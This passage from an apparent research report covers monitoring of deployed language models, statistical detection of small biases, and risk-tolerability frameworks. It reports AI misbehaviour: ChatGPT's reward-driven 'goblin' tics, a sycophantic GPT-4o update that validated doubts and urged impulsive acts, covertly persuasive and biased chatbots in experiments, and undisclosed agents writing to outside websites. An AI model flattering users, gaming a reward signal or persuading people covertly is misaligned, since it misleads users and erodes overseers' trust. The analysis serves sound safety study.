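Researchers without any access to users' conversations have to create their own. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts, which received no alerts. OpenAI replied that most of the tests may have ended before the parental controls became active, which can take several hours. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long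 enough. Tests like these can show that a safeguard fails under certain conditions, but only OpenAI can count how often it fails for real families.

Business use is the largest gap in monitoring. Clio's first study, the disempowerment study, the 2026 pilot and the replay study by Williams and colleagues all left out business customers. Companies have good reasons to keep their data confidential, but these are the customers that build models into hiring and lending software. An employer can compare pass rates among its own applicants, but it seldom has the hundreds of thousands of applications needed to detect a half-point difference. The developer's systems may process enough applications across all employers, but the developer often does not know who was qualified or who got the job.

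## Three faults found after release

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several faults that passed their tests and reached users. Three cases are documented well enough to compare: a habit of mentioning goblins, an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and a set of server bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and employees began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to check for those words too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors and were mostly harmless, so the habit can serve as a test of detection without arguments about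 how much damage it did.

OpenAI reports that the habit developed gradually, without the drop in test scores or jump in a training metric that reveals many bugs. It doesn't say how often "goblin" appeared before the launch. If the rate was 1 in 10,000 answers, detecting the rise would have taken about 96,000 answers from each model, or about 360,000 with a correction for testing 10,000 words at once. Given the scale of its replay tests, OpenAI could have run a test of this size, but someone would still have had to think of counting words.

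The rise did not look alarming at the time. A few months later, employees and users noticed a much bigger one with GPT-5.4. In a Hacker News post, *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a user estimated that the word appeared in more than half of their conversations.

The first clue to the cause came from splitting ChatGPT's traffic by personality, a setting that changes the assistant's tone. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of all the other settings combined. PC Gamer reports that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% with Nerdy, 737% with Quirky, 265% with Friendly and 64% with the default, and fell with Efficient and Professional. If each setting had started with 1 mention per 10,000 responses, detecting the change would have taken about 2,000 responses from each model with Nerdy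 and about 500,000 with the default.

The Nerdy setting's instructions called for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. To explain the rest, OpenAI used Codex to compare training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style favored the creature words in 76.2% of datasets. An unbiased signal would favor them in about half. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but 76.2% requires at least 21. If the datasets were independent, an unbiased signal would favor the words in 16 or more of 21 about 1% of the time.

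OpenAI had applied this reward only in the Nerdy setting, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop in which some rewarded answers mentioned goblins, developers reused model answers as training examples, and the model became more likely to produce the word. The training examples for GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins many times. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

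OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after it first measured the rise. It also removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model never had a Nerdy setting, but its use of the creature words rose again. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress mentions of goblins.

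### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI has not published the share of replies affected, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. The fault was easy to see. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report the example in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

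OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In a live test, one that employees called HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it felt off.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some expert testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and the company released the model because users in the live test had liked it.

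A larger live test would only have made OpenAI more confident that HH was the better version, because people tend to like flattery. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews three experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which the 2,405 participants trusted and preferred assistants that validated them. A direct test for sycophancy could have been small. If the share of sycophantic replies rose from 10% to 25%, about 100 prompts per version would be enough to detect the increase.

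Users complained as soon as the model was released, although the people in the live test had seemed satisfied. The larger number of users may be part of the reason. If one person in 10,000 complains publicly, a test on 100,000 people produces ten complaints, while a release to 500 million produces 50,000. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI was sure that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

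OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Testing the changes separately could not have revealed a problem caused by their combination.

The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over problems with a model's behavior even when live tests looked good. It also said it would give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

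A purpose-built measure can now detect much smaller differences. Wu and colleagues cite an Anthropic audit with about 4,000 automated investigations of each model. On a ten-point scale for sycophancy, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77. If the scores had a standard deviation of one point, that gap would be 7.6 standard errors, though few users would notice it.

The rollback did not remove all of the flattery. It restored a version from late March, known as GG, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had both been too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in math, science and coding. A live test comparing HH only with GG could not have revealed the flattery they shared.

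Signs of trouble had appeared in March, when Altman and other executives received emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence campaigns, and did not yet search conversations for psychological distress. GPT-5, which was less validating, became the default model in August, more than three months after the rollback.

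### Three bugs in Claude's servers

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude reported answers that were worse than usual or inconsistent. Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that run its models, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), which summarizes the company's postmortem. The bugs lowered the quality of answers without favoring any group or opinion, but they were hard to detect for some of the same reasons a small bias is.

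The first fault was an error in routing requests by context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a running notice about the incident, states that the error affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 and had more impact from August 29. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of them. The second fault, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips, corrupted some answers from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and from Sonnet 4 for about eight. The third, in the compiler that prepares code for those chips, interfered with the step that picks out the most likely next words and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

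The bugs caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to any single cause and at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run in more places, which implies the existing ones had been too weak.

An average over all requests can easily hide a fault like this. Suppose a faulty group of servers handles 1% of requests and lowers accuracy on them by ten percentage points. Overall accuracy then falls by 0.1 points. If accuracy is near 50%, detecting that drop would take about 3.9 million questions before the change and as many after it. If the group handles 16% of requests, the drop is 1.6 points, and about 15,000 questions before and after are enough. Comparing the faulty servers directly with the others takes only about 400 questions on each, but the developer has to know which servers to compare.

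Users notice individual bad answers, even when the average barely changes. If 1% of requests go wrong at random, someone who sends 50 has about a 40% chance of getting at least one bad answer. Thousands of people can therefore have a valid complaint while evaluation scores look normal.

Users noticed the problems first, and Anthropic credited their detailed reports with helping it isolate the bugs. The company opened an incident in early September, about a month after the first bug appeared. On September 9 it announced that it had fixed two bugs and was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. By September 12 it had found the causes of all the reported problems.

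Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, objected that Anthropic's remedies relied on more evaluations when the compiler bug called for unit tests, which automatically check individual pieces of code. He has a point about this type of bug. If engineers run the same calculation on two kinds of chip, a single clear mismatch can reveal the fault, whereas an evaluation has to detect its effect on the average quality of answers.

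A similar problem arose in 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding tool in March and April. The first reduced how long the model reasoned by default, the second contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and the third added an instruction to write less. Each affected different users on different dates, and at first neither evaluations nor employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems users reported. Two unrelated changes also hid the bug in the second change from Anthropic's engineers.

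The instruction to write less passed several weeks of testing before release. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop. If that means three percentage points, and the two versions of the instructions gave different results on 20% of tasks, reliably detecting the drop would take about 1,700 tasks.

### What made the faults hard to find

The most obvious of these faults lasted the shortest time. OpenAI withdrew HH within about five days, while the routing bug lasted a month and the goblins more than five months. But three cases are too few to establish a rule, and OpenAI had little reason to fix the goblins quickly.

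More data would have helped in some of these cases more than in others. For sycophancy, OpenAI needed a different measurement, because its existing one favored the worse model. For the goblins, it had plenty of data once someone chose which word to count. Larger evaluations would have helped Anthropic, but separating requests by server would have saved most of the work. Comparing personalities also gave OpenAI its first lead on the goblins, because the Nerdy setting immediately stood out.

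People noticed each of these faults before the company's tests identified it. These cases don't show that people usually notice faults first, because a fault that nobody notices never becomes a published case.

### Faults that nobody reports

Suppose a company's models have 100 faults, 20 obvious and 80 subtle. People notice 90% of the obvious ones and 5% of the subtle ones, so the company learns of 18 obvious faults and 4 subtle ones. Anyone who studied only those 22 would think that about 80% of faults are obvious, though the true share is 20%.

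We can't estimate how many such biases exist or how long they last from these three cases or from public complaints. Wu and colleagues collected 28 public discussions and reviews of language models' writing habits, and concluded that such sources cannot show how common a habit is, because nobody knows how many conversations they represent. Complaints also come from people who saw the model's answers, which rejected job applicants do not see.

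Companies also choose which faults to disclose. OpenAI published its explanation of the goblins on April 29, 2026. A day earlier, according to a post reproduced in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the researcher Ethan Mollick had pointed out the instruction OpenAI had added to Codex. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a more serious omission. One day after independent researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its AI agents wrote to outside websites.

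Later that month, OpenAI introduced a voluntary disclosure policy in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. The policy may lead OpenAI to disclose more of the faults it knows about, but the company can't disclose faults it has missed.

Automated searches can find some faults that people miss. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used AI judges to examine ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and some of the faults they found appeared to be imperceptible to people. But a search that starts from such conversations is likely to miss flattery that users enjoy and harm to people outside the conversation.

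Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many faults remain. Suppose complaints reveal 20 faults, an automated search reveals 15, and 10 are on both lists. The automated search found half of the faults that complaints revealed. If it also found half of all faults, there are about 30, and the two searches together have missed about five. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same obvious faults, which is likely here.

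A developer can measure more directly what its monitoring misses by planting faults. It could train a half-point bias into an internal copy of a model, add that copy's answers to the records its monitoring team examines, and see whether the team finds the bias. Repeating this with biases of different sizes would show how often the team detects each size without a complaint to guide it.

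## Whether small effects add up to real harm

A developer that has measured a bias still doesn't know how much harm it does. A model's output usually changes nothing until someone acts on it, and people may ignore it, correct it or do what they would have done anyway. Psychologists have had a similar argument about whether small effects in the laboratory have consequences in society.

### The dispute over small effects

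The Implicit Association Test is a computer task that measures how readily people associate groups, such as Black and White people, with good or bad words. *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015) compared two reviews of how well the scores predict racial discrimination. One found an average correlation of 0.236. The other found 0.148 and called the test a poor predictor. At these correlations, the scores explained roughly 2% to 6% of the variation in behavior.

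Greenwald and colleagues replied that a small effect can still matter if it applies to many people at once or to the same person many times. As an example of the first case, they used the lower correlation to calculate that the gap between police stops of Black and White people in New York would be about 10,000 a year smaller if every officer scored one standard deviation below the average instead of one above it.

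For repeated effects, they compare two groups whose members have slightly different chances of getting through each of k events without a setback:

difference in final success = p₁ᵏ − p₂ᵏ

If people in one group have a 99% chance of getting through each of a series of independent events and people in another have a 98% chance, the shares still remaining differ by one percentage point after one event, 8.7 points after ten and 17.4 points after 25.

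*Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2015), a reply from the team behind the lower estimate, objects that these thought experiments apply laboratory results to noisy real-world settings and depend on untested, arguably untenable assumptions. Its subtitle calls the societal significance of the effects "unknown", which is a weaker claim than that they are harmless.

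The objection has merit. The police example holds only if a lower score would cause an officer to make fewer biased stops, and it uses differences between precincts as a proxy for differences between officers. The formula for repeated effects holds only if every event carries the same bias, events are independent, and a single setback is enough to cause failure.

Auditing a language model avoids part of this dispute, because an audit measures the model's decisions directly instead of predicting them from a test score. The screening model's half-point gap is equivalent to a correlation of 0.005, about a thirtieth of the lower estimate for the association test, yet it accounts for all 50,000 lost passes.

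The effect of a small bias over repeated screens depends on whether an applicant must pass all of them or only one. If an applicant must pass five screens, with a 50.0% chance at each for one group and 49.5% for the other, about 4.9% fewer people from the second group pass all five. If the applicant needs to pass only one of ten screens, more than 99.8% of both groups succeed, and the gap shrinks to about 0.01 percentage points.

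### A small bias in promotions

In 1996, Martell, Lane and Emrich published an influential simulation that showed how a small gender bias in performance ratings can produce a large gap at the top of a company. *simulator.py*, a public re-implementation, models a company with 1,425 positions on eight levels, from 500 at the bottom to 10 at the top. It draws each person's rating from a bell curve and lowers the women's ratings slightly. In each round, a random 15% of the staff leave, the highest-rated people on each level move up to fill the vacancies above them, and the company hires new staff at the bottom. This repeats until all the original employees have left.

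A simpler calculation shows why the gap grows. Suppose gender accounts for 1% of the variation in ratings, which puts the average woman's rating a fifth of a standard deviation below the average man's. If the company promoted the better-rated half of its staff, women would make up 46% of those promoted. If the ten top jobs, which are only 0.7% of all positions, went to the ten highest-rated people, women would hold about 36% of them. Because people keep the same rating for life, seven promotions in a row work much like one very strict cutoff. On a bell curve, the stricter the cutoff, the larger the relative effect of a small difference in averages.

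Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, replicated the 1996 simulation and found that the men's advantage takes decades of typical promotion cycles to build up. The result also requires that the average gap in ratings stay constant, that men's and women's ratings vary equally, and that people leave at random at a low, steady rate. When departures depended more on performance, the effect of the bias shrank. Differences in the spread of men's and women's ratings could matter more than the difference in their averages.

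Other simulations suggest the result doesn't depend on one exact design. Du, Nordell and Joseph (2021), in *Insidious Nonetheless*, replaced the general rating bias with six specific ones, such as giving women less credit for a successful project. On average, men gained 3% more credit than women from a success. After 20 promotion cycles, men dominated the upper levels. The most frequent biases contributed most to this gap, more than the unequal assignment of rare projects that counted three times as much. *Bias in Context*, a simulation of hiring, found that small biases had sizable consequences even when employers used extremely valid assessments.

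A simulation can show that a small bias is enough to produce a gap, but not that it did so in real companies. In Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich's *Simulating Gender Stratification* (2007), a 5% bias alone left women with more than 17% of upper-level jobs, the researchers' target share for the simulation. Kordsmeyer et al. (2026), in *Gender differences in performance and development potential and resulting impacts on promotions*, point out that companies promote men at higher rates even when ratings barely differ, so something besides the ratings must contribute.

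A language model meets some of these conditions better than a group of managers does. It can apply the same bias to every employee in a company, and to applicants at thousands of companies at once. But developers replace models within months, and a new version may have the opposite bias, as Gao and colleagues found for race in hiring. A bias that changes direction every year or two would not build up over decades as it does in the simulation.

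### A small risk spread over a whole population

In the 1980s, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that a small change in risk across a whole population can matter more than a large change among the few people at high risk. Suppose 1,000 people in a city have a 10% chance of a heart attack over some period, and the other 99,000 have a 0.5% chance. The high-risk group will have about 100 heart attacks and everyone else about 495. A drug that halves the risk in the high-risk group prevents about 50. A change in diet that lowers everyone else's risk by 15% prevents about 74, although each person's risk falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

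A small shift in an average also pushes more people into a dangerous range. If blood pressure follows a bell curve and the average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, the share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average rises from 2.3% to 2.9%, an increase of about a quarter.

Greenwald and colleagues give an example of a small effect that adds up. In a trial of male physicians, aspirin lowered the share who had a heart attack from 2.16% to 1.27%, a correlation of only 0.035. They estimate that the same reduction among the 46 million American men aged 50 or older would prevent about 420,000 heart attacks in five years. The estimate assumes those men would respond as the physicians did, and it leaves out the bleeding that aspirin can cause.

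A slight fault in a model's health advice could do more damage than a severe but rare one. If the slight fault raises the risk of an illness by 1 in 100,000 for 100 million people, it causes 1,000 cases. A severe fault that gives 5,000 people a 10% risk causes 500. This comparison holds only if the slight fault raises the risk even for people whose risk was low to begin with. If the illness occurs only above some level of exposure, a small increase among people far below that level does no harm.

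### Whether biased models change what people think

The best test so far of a biased assistant in everyday use is Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). The researchers built their own chatbot and paid participants to use it for four weeks to build their trust in it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to use either the ordinary chatbot or a secretly biased version for eight weeks. The biased version had instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fit naturally into the conversation. Some of the people using the ordinary chatbot had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

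Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month.

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its standard error is 0.018, so the minimum detectable effect in an ordinary two-sided test is about 0.05, which is larger than the effect the study found. The interval for the one-point change in support runs from −1.6 to +3.7 points. Among 100 million users, a change in that range could mean a million changed opinions, several million, or none. If the one-point effect is real, it is larger than the effect of the Facebook message that brought tens of thousands of people to the polls.

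The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to the persuasive version never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to encourage it. But rarity explains only part of the weak effect, because a passing mention also persuades less than a conversation devoted to the subject. Among people who heard the assigned argument at least once because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068, less than a fifth of that of the open conversation.

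The final survey took place within days after the covert persuasion ended, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts. In a separate test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favored social media or gave a balanced view. The favorable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The weekly surveys on basic income showed no sign that the covert effect grew with repetition.

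Participants also became slightly more likely to think the covert version was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. An unintended bias might be even weaker than this deliberate campaign, but it could affect every topic users raise rather than the single topic the campaign covered.

### Whether they change what people do

People seem to follow a model more closely when it recommends a decision. In an experiment described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 528 people chose candidates to interview for 16 jobs. Each round included four equally qualified men, two White and two Asian, Black or Hispanic, plus an unqualified candidate to disguise the study's purpose. Without recommendations, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations were as biased as those of real models, participants'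 choices showed the same preference. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90% of the time.

The participants were online volunteers with no stake in whom they picked, and professional recruiters may be more careful. Still, the result weakens the common reassurance that a human reviews the AI's recommendations. In a survey cited by the lead author, 80% of organizations with AI hiring tools said they reject no applicant without human review, but that review removes little of the bias if the reviewer usually accepts the recommendation.

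A model's bias can also pass into what people write with it. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), 123 students wrote career plans for fictional graduates with a biased model, a neutral model or no model. A classifier measured the share of sentences that described the graduate as independent or ambitious. In plans the biased model wrote alone, this share was 34.3 percentage points higher for men than for women. The gap was 24.2 points when students wrote with that model and 3.2 points when they wrote with the neutral one.

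The neutral model's own essays had a gap of 1.9 points. The two models therefore differed by 32.4 points, and the students who used them differed by 21 points, so about 65% of the bias passed to the students. With so few students, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to all of it. The researchers had also told the biased model to stereotype, which made its bias far stronger than the ones this report covers. Students might absorb a different share of a subtle bias.

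Students without a model had a gap of 11.7 points. The biased model added only 12.5 points to that gap, and the neutral model may have reduced stereotyping, though that reduction could be due to chance.

Warning people about a model's bias may not do much to reduce its effect. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, whose opinions moved toward those in a biased assistant's autocomplete suggestions. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning participants before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift.

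### A null result with little power

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs that language models had influenced forecasts on Metaculus, a site where volunteers estimate the probability of future events. Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's forecast from before November 1 with its first forecast after February 1, 2023, to see whether the crowd had moved toward the answers three language models gave.

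The crowd's forecasts had moved closer to the models', but both were also closer to what eventually happened. After adjusting for that, Spiro estimated that the crowd had closed 2.3% of the distance to the models' forecasts. If the models put an event at 60% and the crowd started at 50%, the crowd would have moved to 50.23%. The standard error on the 2.3% estimate was 2.5 percentage points, so the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

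If the true influence were exactly 2.3%, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time, so a nonsignificant result would be likely even though the influence was real. The minimum detectable effect was 6.3%. The 95% interval runs from −2.7% to +7.3%, which rules out a very strong influence on this crowd but not one of several percent. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect a 2.3% influence, but the study's standard error implies that it would take about 1,300.

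The timing and the participants also made any influence hard to detect. ChatGPT had been public for only two months when the second reading began, and Spiro used later models to represent what it might have said. Metaculus forecasters were considerably more accurate than any of the models, so had little reason to defer to them. Recruiters who see a recommendation beside every application are in a very different position.

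### From a changed output to a harm estimate

To estimate harm, a developer needs to know how much the bias changes the output, how often people act on it, what they would have done without the model, and how much harm each changed action causes. For the screening model, these combine as

lost job offers = applications × share followed × (model's bias − bias without the model) × offers per pass

Suppose the model processes 10 million applications from the disadvantaged group. An audit with 15,700 pairs, 5% of them discordant, has measured a bias of 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 0.85. Recruiters follow between half and all of the model's recommendations, a rough range based on the hiring and writing experiments. One in ten applicants who pass gets an offer, though the rate could be anywhere from one in 20 to one in five. For now, assume that recruiters would show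 no bias without the model.

| Quantity | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's bias, in percentage points | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Share of recommendations followed | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Job offers per pass | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Lost job offers | 375 | 4,000 | 17,000 |

The three quantities are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest at once. If their errors are independent, a more reasonable range is about 900 to 10,000 lost offers. The central estimate is less than a tenth of the 50,000 lost passes. Other applicants will probably get most of these jobs, so the total number of people hired may hardly change, and the harm is mainly unfair treatment of one group.

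The number of people affected by the lost offers depends on how often each person applies. If 10 million people apply once each, 4,000 of them lose an offer. If 500,000 people send 20 applications each, they also lose 4,000 offers, but many of the people who lose one get another. With a 5% chance of an offer per application, the bias leaves only about 1,500 more people with no offer. That number assumes that the outcomes of a person's applications are independent. If most employers use the same model, a résumé that fails at one company may fail at the rest for the same reason, which would concentrate the losses on fewer people.

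The assumption that recruiters are unbiased matters most, because the result can reverse if it is false. If recruiters working alone would disadvantage the same group by two percentage points, the model's half-point bias would be an improvement, and that group would gain about 12,000 offers. An employer could test the assumption by hiding the model's recommendations for a random share of applications. Detecting a half-point difference that way would take nearly 1.3 million applications, as many as the live comparison of two screening models.

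## How safety regulators treat risks to individuals and to society

A developer who estimates that a bias causes 4,000 lost job offers must still decide whether that bias is small enough to accept. Regulators of factories, nuclear plants and airlines have faced a similar question for decades, mostly about deaths, and some have answered it with numerical limits.

### The British framework

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks from work. In 1986, the head of a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a planned nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk is tolerable. The result, HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". People accept a risk when they are willing to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust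 that someone is controlling it, and still want it reduced if possible.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, sets out the general version. It divides risks into three regions and gives guideline figures for the risk of death:

| Region | One person's risk of death per year | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Stop the activity or make it safer, whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
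| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable, and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

The public limit applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE says all these figures are guidelines to interpret with common sense and that the upper limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999/2000, for example, the risk of death at work in construction was about 1 in 21,000.

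The framework's strictness comes mostly from the words "reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the court held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may refuse a precaution only if that burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a precaution is still compulsory when its burden slightly outweighs its benefit.

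To make the comparison, HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million in 2001, and at twice that for deaths from cancer. The figure is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If the average person would pay £10 to reduce a risk of death by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 people would together pay £1 million for reductions that add up to one expected death prevented.

HSE has not fixed the point at which a safety measure's cost becomes grossly disproportionate to its benefit. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn HSE note for inspectors of major chemical sites, mentions a suggested maximum cost-to-benefit ratio of ten. Near the unacceptable region, an operator might then have to spend up to £10 for every £1 of benefit.

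The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now oversees Britain's nuclear sites, still uses the framework and describes the tolerability of risk as central to its approach.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

A chemical plant beside a housing estate may pose a very small risk to each resident, yet a single explosion could kill hundreds of them. Regulators call the risk of many deaths in one accident societal risk. They plot it on a frequency–number (FN) curve, which shows how often they expect an accident to kill N or more people.

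HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The agency derived its criteria from the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk that remained after improvements to be just tolerable. It warns that the criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations.

To cover accidents of other sizes, a regulator can draw a limit line, which TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives in this form:

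frequency of accidents with N or more deaths ≤ C / N^α

The constant C sets the height of the line, and α sets its steepness. An accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer if α is 1, and 100 times rarer if α is 2. The Dutch criterion for chemical plants used an α of 2 and a C of 0.001. HSE's withdrawn guidance extended the British figure with an α of 1, which makes C equal to 0.01.

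| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended | Dutch criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The steeper Dutch line treats 1,000 deaths in one explosion as far worse than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents. Its defenders point to the public's strong aversion to disasters. Britain moved away from this approach. In guidance that has since been withdrawn, HSE explained that research had cast doubt on building this aversion into the mathematics, and it preferred the expected number of deaths as a measure.

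The Dutch numbers had less legal force than the table suggests, although they look much stricter. According to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for Dutch local governments, the line for societal risk was a guide value, and municipalities had some freedom in how they dealt with it. The hard legal limit was the limit on risk to individuals, at 1 in a million a year.

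The Netherlands has since moved away from the curve, after an evaluation found that it did not match how officials and citizens think about danger. A planning act in force since January 2024 relies instead on "attention areas", where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Authorities now decide which protective measures each area needs, according to Omgevingsweb, a Dutch site on planning law. The province of Zuid-Holland still includes a guide value in its own rules, according to its *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels*.

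### A tiny risk and a billion users

Suppose a fault in an assistant's health advice raises each user's risk of death by 1 in 10 million a year. That is a tenth of the level HSE considers broadly acceptable, and equal to the risk of death by lightning. HSE says people treat the lightning risk as negligible because it is so low and lightning usually kills one person at a time. Among a billion users, the fault would cause an expected 100 deaths a year.

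The societal criteria don't cover this fault either, because the deaths occur one by one. HSE's limit concerns 50 or more deaths in a single accident, and the Dutch rules define a group as ten or more. Extending HSE's limit to single deaths would allow one fatal accident per century, and the assistant would exceed that rate by a factor of 10,000. But HSE designed the limit for one industrial site, and a whole country's road traffic would also exceed the extended limit.

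TU Delft makes the same point about a car with a technical fault. If the fault causes 100 deaths a year across 10 million cars, society may find that unacceptable, even though each driver would face the same risk if the manufacturer had sold only 1,000.

HSE also accepts that a risk can be low for each person while the total across the population is unacceptable, as judged by the public and political response to an event such as a railway disaster. However, it gives no figure for an unacceptable total, and a mild bias may never produce an event that prompts such a response.

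HSE sometimes acts on a risk below its own lower boundary, as it did with domestic gas. In the late 1990s, the average risk of death from gas in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, or roughly 38 deaths a year in a population of 57 million. HSE responded with firm enforcement and publicity, partly because some landlords were endangering their tenants by skipping cheap safety checks. The unfairness of the risk seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of deaths.

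The duty to take reasonably practicable precautions comes closer to covering the assistant's fault, because the value of a precaution depends on how many people it protects. If preventing a death is valued at £1 million, removing the fault would be worth £100 million a year with a billion users, but only £100 a year with a thousand. A £5 million repair would cost far less than its benefit for the large product, but its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit for the small one.

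But a regulator might never do that calculation. HSE's withdrawn guidance assumed that, when the individual risk is below 1 in a million, an operator who follows good practice needs no further measures, although the operator should at least consider obvious and cheap ones. A regulator who used individual risk to decide which cases to examine closely would not examine the assistant.

### A limit on the national total

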